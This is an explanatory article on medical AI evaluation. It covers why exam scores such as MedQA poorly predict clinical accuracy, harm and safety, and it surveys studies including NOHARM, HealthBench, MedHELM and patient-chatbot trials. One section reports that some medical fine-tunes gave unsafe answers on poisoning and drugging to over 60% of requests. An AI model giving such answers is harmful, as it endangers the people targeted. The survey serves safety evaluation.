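About 42% of the medical exam scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. In a check on known scores, the estimates were off by about two points on average, which is accurate enough for this purpose. A bigger problem is that each clinical task had results for only 3.6 models on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the correlation for any single task is very rough.

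### Why a correlation can't certify a model

The range of models tested may explain why Kim and Yoon's results differ from those of Alaa and colleagues. Kim and Yoon included everything from small early models to GPT-4o, and exam scores can separate models that far apart. Scores can be much less useful for comparing similar models, just as age predicts children's reading skill well across a whole primary school but hardly at all within one class, where everyone is about the same age. Developers who advertise a two-point lead on MedQA are comparing models that are too similar for the scores to predict much.

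Even a correlation of 0.59 between MedQA rank and clinical rank leaves a lot of uncertainty about how any one model will rank clinically. Differences in MedQA rank account for roughly a third of the variation in clinical rank (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Knowing a model's MedQA rank narrows the likely range of its clinical rank by only about a fifth.

Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and accuracy on real cases wouldn't be enough to certify a model, because a correlation describes a group of models and doesn't set how accurate each one must be. Three models could score 70%, 80% and 90% on an exam and 30%, 40% and 50% on real cases. The exam would rank them correctly, but the best model would still get half the real cases wrong. To certify a model, someone has to set a minimum accuracy on real cases and then test whether the model meets it.

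An average can also hide a weakness on one disease. When Hager and colleagues tested the medical model Meditron on hospital records, it matched or outperformed the other models on appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. But it failed on cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, because it diagnosed most of those patients with "gallstones" without mentioning the inflammation. A hospital would have to test Meditron on patients with cholecystitis to find this out.

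### When the model has to gather the information

Hager and colleagues took their 2,400 cases from MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All the patients had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and each had one of those four illnesses. The researchers tested Llama 2 and four models built from it. They couldn't test GPT-4 or Med-PaLM 2 because MIMIC's rules at the time barred them from sending records to outside companies.

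In the easier version of the test, the models received all the relevant information at once. Four hospital doctors also took this version of the test for 80 of the patients. The German doctors, who were still in training, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors'. According to Hager and colleagues, Llama 2 and the two medical models in the study had matched or beaten ChatGPT on medical exams.

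In the harder version, the model started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans. Accuracy on the 2,400 cases fell from 58.8% to 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8% to 54.9% for Open Assistant and from 65.1% to 53.9% for WizardLM. The two medical models couldn't be tested this way because their developers hadn't trained them to follow instructions.

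Some of the reasons would never show up in a vignette. WizardLM's requests included a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although the guidelines for all four illnesses call for one. A vignette already supplies the examination findings. Llama 2 Chat classified only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range printed next to them.

The amount and order of information also affected accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher when it got only the patient's history and the imaging reports than when it got all the information. Reordering the same information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. A doctor would already have to suspect the diagnosis to know which order to use.

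These cases were easier than those an emergency department would see. Every patient had to have laboratory results and an abdominal scan, and in practice abdominal pain can also turn out to be a heart attack or nothing serious. The researchers did, however, leave out patients whose history already named the illness, remove the radiologists' conclusions from scan reports, and mask any remaining mention of the diagnosis.

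The models of 2024 are now well out of date. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., November 2026), which Hager co-wrote, reports results on a larger test of the same kind, with 10,000 cases and 19 illnesses. The model must specify each examination or test it requests, such as an examination of the abdomen or a troponin test, which detects heart damage. If the hospital never did that test, the model is told that the lab can't perform it. The larger models diagnosed 82 to 88% of cases correctly, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model.

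That is a big improvement on 45 to 55%, even allowing for the different cases, and exam scores rose over the same period. The new scores are not evidence that the models match the doctors' 87.5% and 92.5%, because those doctors saw other patients and had all the information from the start. Reasoning before answering, which usually helps on exams, raised accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite but lowered it for Qwen3.6.

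The new test is still only partway between a vignette and a real patient, because it relies on the original doctors' work. When a model asks for a test that isn't in the record, the refusal is a hint that the treating doctors didn't think it necessary. The cases also come largely from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the outcome. Schwethelm and colleagues note that these summaries may leave out distracting findings, rival explanations and the doctors' uncertainty at the time.

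### A model against two doctors in an emergency department

The strongest result in the models' favour comes from the same Boston hospital. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used 76 randomly selected emergency patients. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two senior internal medicine doctors each read the records as they stood when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point they could list up to five possible diagnoses.

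Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess whether each list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Stage | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
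| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the doctors about 42 and 38. On admission, o1 was right about two more patients than the first doctor. The differences between o1 and the others were statistically significant at the first two stages but not on admission.

On the emergency patients, o1 did better than GPT-4o, as its preview version had on MedQA. This fits the idea that exam scores predict performance on real cases, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a general rule, and o1 had no such lead on MedArena.

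The study is also limited as a comparison with doctors. Two physicians can't represent the profession, and neither was an emergency specialist. They worked from text, so they couldn't see how distressed a patient was, which doctors routinely use at the bedside. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the answers. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often focus more on deciding how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than on naming the exact disease.

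The other five experiments used written cases. In the most quoted result, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five cases about managing patients, compared with 34% for doctors who had used their normal resources in an earlier study. In the newsletter post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that all five experiments rely on such historical comparison groups, so differences between graders and time periods could account for part of the gap.

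The post overstates this point by saying the earlier doctors answered different cases. Brodeur and colleagues reused the same five cases for the 89% and 34% figures. The rest of the objection is fair, because a study that graded both sets of answers together, without labels, would have been more convincing.

The post makes a stronger criticism of how the graders awarded points. One question about unexplained weight loss has 22 items that can earn points, and unnecessary tests lose no points. A model that lists everything can therefore outscore a doctor who orders four sensible tests. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

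Long lists can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 was also free to write long answers and scored only 42% on the same five management cases. In the emergency study, everyone was limited to five diagnoses. It is also the only one of the six studies in which doctors and models worked on the same patients and were scored by the same graders, so it deserves the most weight. The gap between doctors and models in that study was much smaller than 89% against 34%.

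The researchers have become more careful about their own claims. A 2024 version of their paper had "Superhuman performance" in its title, which the *Science* version shortened to "Performance". Brodeur and three of his co-authors also led a January 2026 report on clinical AI. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which describes that report, warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rely on narrow tests that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

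### How few evaluations use real patients, and MedHELM's broader set of tasks

A 2025 review in *JAMA*, cited in Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. Alaa and colleagues found a higher share among the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 40% of which used hospital data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios. These counts cover different sets of studies, and the most cited papers are probably more ambitious than average.

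Stanford HAI compares judging a model by its exam scores to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. Its researchers helped build MedHELM, a collection of tests that covers far more hospital work than an exam does. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) lists 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses and writing up visits to answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed the list. The collection has 37 tests, including MedQA, and 12 of the 13 that its developers created use hospital records.

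One of the public tests asks for medical calculations. In an example from Stanford HAI, a 70-year-old man has poorly controlled blood pressure, unstable results on a blood-clotting test and a past bleed that required a transfusion. The model must calculate his HAS-BLED score, which estimates the risk of serious bleeding. He gets one point for each of those three problems and one for his age, for a total of 4. GPT-4o answered correctly, while Qwen-2.5-7B answered 3.

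MedHELM's developers compared nine models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model won across the 37 tests:

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66 |
| o3-mini | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 |

No model was best in every category. Most scored highest on communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1) and writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85), and lowest on administration (0.53 to 0.63). The developers suggest that administrative work uses data that rarely appears in training. The marking may also contribute to the gap, because AI models graded the clinical notes, while the administrative tests mostly required an exact match with the reference answer, a harsher standard.

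The developers also report that GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on general tests to the 56th on MedHELM, and conclude that general tests can't reliably predict medical performance. But the 56th percentile matches fifth place out of nine, and all nine were strong models. If the general rankings included weaker models, GPT-4o could have dropped that far without being any worse at medicine than at general tasks.

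Fifteen of MedHELM's 22 task groups contain only one test, so a model's score for a task such as scheduling staff may depend on a single set of questions. The developers checked their panel of three model judges against clinicians on only 56 answers from two tests. The judges agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement), which mostly shows how hard these answers are to grade.

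Fourteen of MedHELM's 37 datasets are private. That protects patients and keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders can't inspect the answer keys. The human scores for some of the tests come from separate studies with different rules, so MedHELM can rank models but can't show which of them match a doctor. MedHELM also didn't measure whether a model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, which a doctor would need to know before relying on its answer.

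## What an accuracy figure leaves out about harm

Accuracy gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether the questions come from an exam or hospital records. The invented 24-year-old with the kidney infection needs antibiotics soon, because the bacteria can spread into her blood. Recommending them for a few days longer than necessary would be a small mistake, but telling her to rest and drink water instead could kill her. Either answer would lose one mark on a question about what to do next.

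### How the more accurate model can do more harm

A severity-weighted score counts those two mistakes differently. It multiplies the rate of each kind of error by a number for how bad that error is, then adds the results. The table shows this calculation for two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions.

| | Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 | 940 | 900 |
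| Mild errors | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Moderate errors | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Severe errors | 24 | 30 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | | **94%** | **90%** |
| **Expected harm per 1,000 answers** | | **820** | **320** |

Model A is four points more accurate, but its expected harm is about two and a half times as high. Its 30 severe errors account for 720 of its total of 820. Even if a severe error counted only as much as a moderate one, Model B's total would still be lower, at 240 compared with 340. For two models with closer totals, the choice of weights could decide which one looks safer.

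Accuracy also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know." Some human exams deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average (1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). MedQA scores include no such deduction. With a real patient, the best reply may be a question, such as whether she is pregnant, or advice to see a doctor today. An exam question whose only options are four diagnoses gives no credit for either.

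### NOHARM: errors in advice to doctors

In 2023, physicians rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers as a whole for likelihood of harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues instead had specialists rate each separate action a model might recommend.

The test has 100 cases based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details to protect privacy. They also made ten variants of each case, with differences that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history.

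The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases, including tests, drugs, referrals and things to tell the patient. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

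Wu and colleagues report main results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

In one case, a doctor asks whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma can continue nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a serious reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with drugs to reduce the reaction and a slower infusion.

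The harm rates don't predict how many patients would be hurt, because they are calculated as if a doctor follows the advice exactly and does nothing else. In practice, the outcome depends partly on how people use a model. The model judge was also strict, often counting a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the invented example above are those NOHARM uses for its overall score. Wu and colleagues chose them because they produced stable rankings, so the weights don't measure how much worse a severe error is for patients.

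Exam accuracy probably explains little of the eightfold difference in severe errors, since many recent models have similar, very high exam scores. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error on NOHARM, but two tools of this kind scored below general-purpose models on MedQA in the *Nature Medicine* comparison of June 2026. Although the studies may not have tested the same products, MedQA would have been a poor guide to which type of system did better on NOHARM.

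*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions did more harm than wrong recommendations. Across six models, the mean severity score ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions and was about 0.6 or lower for wrong recommendations. Exams rarely detect omissions, because the test-taker only has to pick one answer from a list that already includes it.

### HealthBench: average answers and worst answers

OpenAI's HealthBench also scores free-text answers. Physicians wrote a rubric for each health conversation, listing what a good answer should include or avoid. A model judge checks the answer against each item. A rubric for the woman with the kidney infection might give points for telling her to get treatment today and for asking about pregnancy, and deduct points for saying the infection will clear up by itself.

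A chart from OpenAI shows GPT-4o at 32.0% and o3 at 59.8% on HealthBench. The rubrics reward completeness and clear communication as well as safety, so a model can miss a warning sign and make up the points elsewhere. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that a version called HealthBench Consensus keeps only 34 important criteria that several physicians had confirmed. On that version, the seven OpenAI models in the chart scored between 82.6% and 92.8%, much closer together than on the full test.

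HealthBench also measures how bad a model's worst answers are. TechRound reports that OpenAI asked each model the same question 16 times and found that the worst score could be a third lower than the average. The voting used for Med-PaLM 2 does the opposite, because it hides occasional bad answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question 2% of the time. A vote among 11 answers would almost never choose it. But if 16 patients each asked that question once, the chance that at least one would get the dangerous answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%.

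MedQA scores predicted HealthBench scores fairly well in the *Nature Medicine* comparison. The five systems ranked in the same order on both tests, except that the top two changed places.

The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length so that models can't gain points just by writing more. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI created the test, ran the rival Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 to grade them. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how bad the worst answers were.

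*InclusionMed* (2026), an open project for testing medical AI, ran HealthBench Professional on its own in November. It had dropped the original HealthBench because the scores no longer separated models well enough. It also broke the results down by type of task. The table shows six of its ten leading models:

| Score out of 100 | Medical understanding | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6 | 59.9 |
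| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 21.0 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between medical understanding and safety and ethics scores is about 0.79, so models that score higher on one usually score higher on the other. But there are large exceptions. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are almost level on medical understanding but 26 points apart on safety and ethics. A buyer who looked only at the medical understanding scores would miss this difference.

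### Requests that a model should refuse

A different kind of harm comes from answering dangerous requests correctly. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 medical questions on subjects such as poisoning, overdose and drugging someone without consent. The safe response is to refuse the harmful details and, where possible, direct the person to proper help. More medical knowledge can make a model more dangerous when it answers such questions. Li and colleagues distinguish their test from broader ones such as CSEDB, which covers both safety and effectiveness in clinical work.

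A model judge from the GPT-5 family decided whether each answer contained unsafe content, and experts checked a sample of the answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1 |
| A medical fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8 |
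| John Snow Labs' JSL-Med-Sft-Llama-3-8B | 62.7 |

Three of the medical models gave unsafe answers to more than 60% of the questions. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training data is harmless. Another medical fine-tune gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the questions, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to have this effect.

Exam scores would not have revealed this problem. On the copy of the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, OpenBioLLM-8B's average was about two points higher than that of Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, so developers choosing by exam average would prefer OpenBioLLM-8B. Li and colleagues tested a slightly later version of the Llama model, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

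A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this measure, so the researchers also scored how helpful the safe answers were. When they put the Llama Guard filter in front of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but so did the helpfulness score, from 96.2 to 1.3. The filter also blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless questions from MedQA.

### Confidence and missing facts

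A doctor who can't check every answer needs to know which ones to doubt. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 99%. The second gives 80 answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 70%, and 14 of them are right. A doctor who checked only those 20 answers could catch six of the second model's ten errors. The first model's confidence scores can't help the doctor choose which answers to check, because they are all the same.

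Nori and colleagues found in their 2023 exam study that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But exam questions contain all the facts needed to answer them, while patients often leave out something important because they don't know it matters.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that started yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, which is a sign of bleeding around the brain. The model's reply includes no question about how quickly the pain peaked. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. The reply is reasonable given what she reported, and an examiner who saw only her message might mark it correct.

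Sivanathan and colleagues also report the results of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, models of this kind identified the diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the histories to a fifth of their information, a well-calibrated model should have become much less confident. But the share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models didn't consider a wider range of diagnoses. In another test they describe, almost no model recognised when missing information had made a question unanswerable.

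Models also tend to accept false information. On a set of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the prompt included a plausible falsehood. MedQA doesn't test for this, because its vignettes are supposed to be true.

### Telling a faulty note from a correct one

Hospitals might use a model to look for mistakes in doctors' notes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models read each note separately and decided whether it contained an error.

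Researchers usually score this task with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged notes that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty notes that the model flags. If half the notes are faulty, a model that flags every note has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67. A model can therefore get a score that looks moderately good without distinguishing any faulty note from a correct one.

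Zhang and Beheshti therefore counted the pairs in which a model got both notes right. Tossing a coin for each note would get both right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse, and the best, Qwen 3 32B, scored 28.0%. Gemma 3 4B flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and got both right in 4.6% of pairs. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores got the fewest pairs right.

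Some of these models are better at spotting errors than "worse than a coin" suggests. A coin would get both notes right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. MedGemma 27B got both right in 23.1% of pairs, and its other results imply that it got both wrong in only about 6%. In the remaining pairs it gave both notes the same verdict, which is an easy mistake to make when they are nearly identical. MedGemma 27B therefore had some ability to spot errors, while Gemma 3 4B had almost none.

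Medical training helped on this test. MedGemma 27B did better than its base model, Gemma 3 27B, which got only 10.2% of pairs right. UltraMedical 8B also did better than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B, by 20.0% to 14.6%, but it was far more likely to answer dangerous requests, a difference that a single "safety score" would hide.

MedGemma 27B, which far outscored Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's runs, also did better on the notes, but it still failed on more than three quarters of the pairs. Zhang and Beheshti tried only one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, which got 42.3% of pairs right on one English set, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model. They didn't test the leading models of 2026, which may do much better.

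### What rubrics and model judges miss

Most of these safety scores depend on a rubric, a model judge or both. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scoring detects dangerous mistakes. The researchers took answers written by o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric and judge. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs of answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

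Answers altered to include a mistake often kept the same score on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose and scored about as well as the original. The rubrics worked best when a criterion covered the specific fact that was wrong. A physician writing a rubric can list what a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every mistake a model might make. A high rubric score is therefore better evidence that an answer covers the right points than that it contains nothing dangerous.

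NOHARM partly avoids this problem because its lists include harmful actions as well as good ones. The researchers asked eight models for both kinds of action to find out what an AI system might suggest. NOHARM could still miss a dangerous action that isn't on its lists.

Physicians also disagree about what counts as a good answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly about answers of middling quality. Disagreement was more than twice as likely when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases would therefore reduce disagreement a little, but most of it remains unexplained. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version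 of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items.

The model judges used in HealthBench and NOHARM agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. But *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that no off-the-shelf model matched physicians' level of agreement on all five of its tasks. On one set of published cases, Claude gave an average score of 71%, compared with physicians' 88%, but it was the most lenient judge on cases from an emergency department.

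Omissions are a particular concern because they cause most of the severe errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges are better at checking what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it leaves out. A model judge may also favour answers from related models. In *IatroBench*, a Claude Opus model graded the answers, and Opus had the lowest omission score of the six models tested. That score may be accurate, but a different judge would have made it more convincing.

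### Newer models and doctors' own errors

Developers can reply that these error rates are falling and that doctors make dangerous mistakes too. Zhang and Beheshti cite estimates of deaths from medical error in the United States that range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand a year. A fair test would compare a model with the care a patient would otherwise receive.

Some evidence supports the developers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher for accuracy, completeness and communication than other physicians who had written answers with unlimited time and internet access. The model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. OpenAI adds that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months,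 based on counts by its own automated monitors. It gives no starting rate, so the remaining number of errors could be large or small.

NOHARM offers more independent evidence. In a trial with 101 generalist physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but scored below the leading models working alone. The same judge scored the doctors and the models using the same rubrics, but doctors may lose more marks for omissions because they are used to writing short notes to colleagues who will fill in the routine steps.

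*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, compared the Chinese medical model of that name with doctors in their first two years of residency. Three experts rated answers to 30 cases about medication safety without knowing who had written them. The average correctness rating was 4.73 out of 5 for the model and 4.53 for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. The median medication-safety rating was 5 for the model and 4 for the doctors. This fits the general pattern that correctness and safety are separate measures. However, the model's developers ran the study, and pharmacists and senior colleagues normally check junior doctors' prescriptions.

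Newer models aren't safer in every respect. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of Li and colleagues' dangerous requests, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.3. Rates for older models are also hard to use as a baseline. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patients' questions. Those figures can't be compared with NOHARM's 2.9%, because the questions and definitions of harm differed.

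Even a rate of 2.9% means potential for severe harm in about one case in 34. That may well be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, since doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in more than a third of the cases. For a patient who could see the specialist tomorrow, the relevant comparison is with the specialist's error rate, which NOHARM didn't measure.

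## What happens when patients and doctors use the models

Exams such as MedQA give a model a complete case and score only its answer. In ordinary use, someone also has to decide what to tell the model, understand the reply and act on it. The invented 24-year-old with the kidney infection might type only that it burns when she urinates, because she blames her sore back on a new mattress. Unless follow-up questions bring out her fever and back pain, the model will probably suggest cystitis. Even if the reply warns her that the infection may have reached a kidney, she still has to notice that warning among everything else in the reply and see a doctor the same day.

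### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study that tested these steps with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

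The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

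The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved:

| Share of cases (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
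| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

People without a chatbot were more likely than chatbot users to name a relevant condition (odds ratio 1.76), but fewer than half of those without one did. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right level of care. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

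The models scored about 26 points lower when talking to a participant than when reading the full scenario, which suggests that participants left out information the models needed. The loss between the conversation and the participant's final answer was larger. In roughly half or more of the conversations where a model named a relevant condition, the final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, so participants chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

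Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

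The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI reports that its newer models ask for missing information more often. Poor communication also can't explain every wrong choice about the level of care, because the models on their own chose correctly only 56% of the time.

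### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether an exam would have predicted these results by giving the same three models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the participants' results.

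Some of that could be noise, since MedQA had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. Three models are also too few to show whether people generally do better with a higher-scoring model. But in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, participants named a relevant condition less often than the model answered exam questions correctly.

Having a second model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people. Johri and colleagues' CRAFT-MD (2025) is a well-known example. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, it assesses whether a model can lead a clinical conversation, collect a complete history and reach the right diagnosis. The model playing the woman with the kidney infection, for example, would have her whole vignette but might open with "it burns when I pee", and the model being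 tested would have to ask about the rest.

*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the CRAFT-MD method to questions from neurosurgical board exams. Diagnostic accuracy fell when the models had to gather the facts through conversation instead of reading them in a vignette. Hager and colleagues had found a similar drop when models had to request examinations and scans from hospital records.

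Simulated patients are still not a substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants in 300 conversations. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. They were also much too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Across scenarios, their scores only weakly predicted how well people chose a level of care, and didn't predict how well people named conditions.

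One likely reason is that a simulated patient with the full vignette gives clear and accurate answers. A model that fails with such a patient will probably fail with real ones too, so these tests are useful for finding weak models. Success with a simulated patient is much weaker evidence that a model will succeed with real ones.

### Chatbots that advise on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. One of its purposes is triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that in 52% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors thought necessary.

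The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

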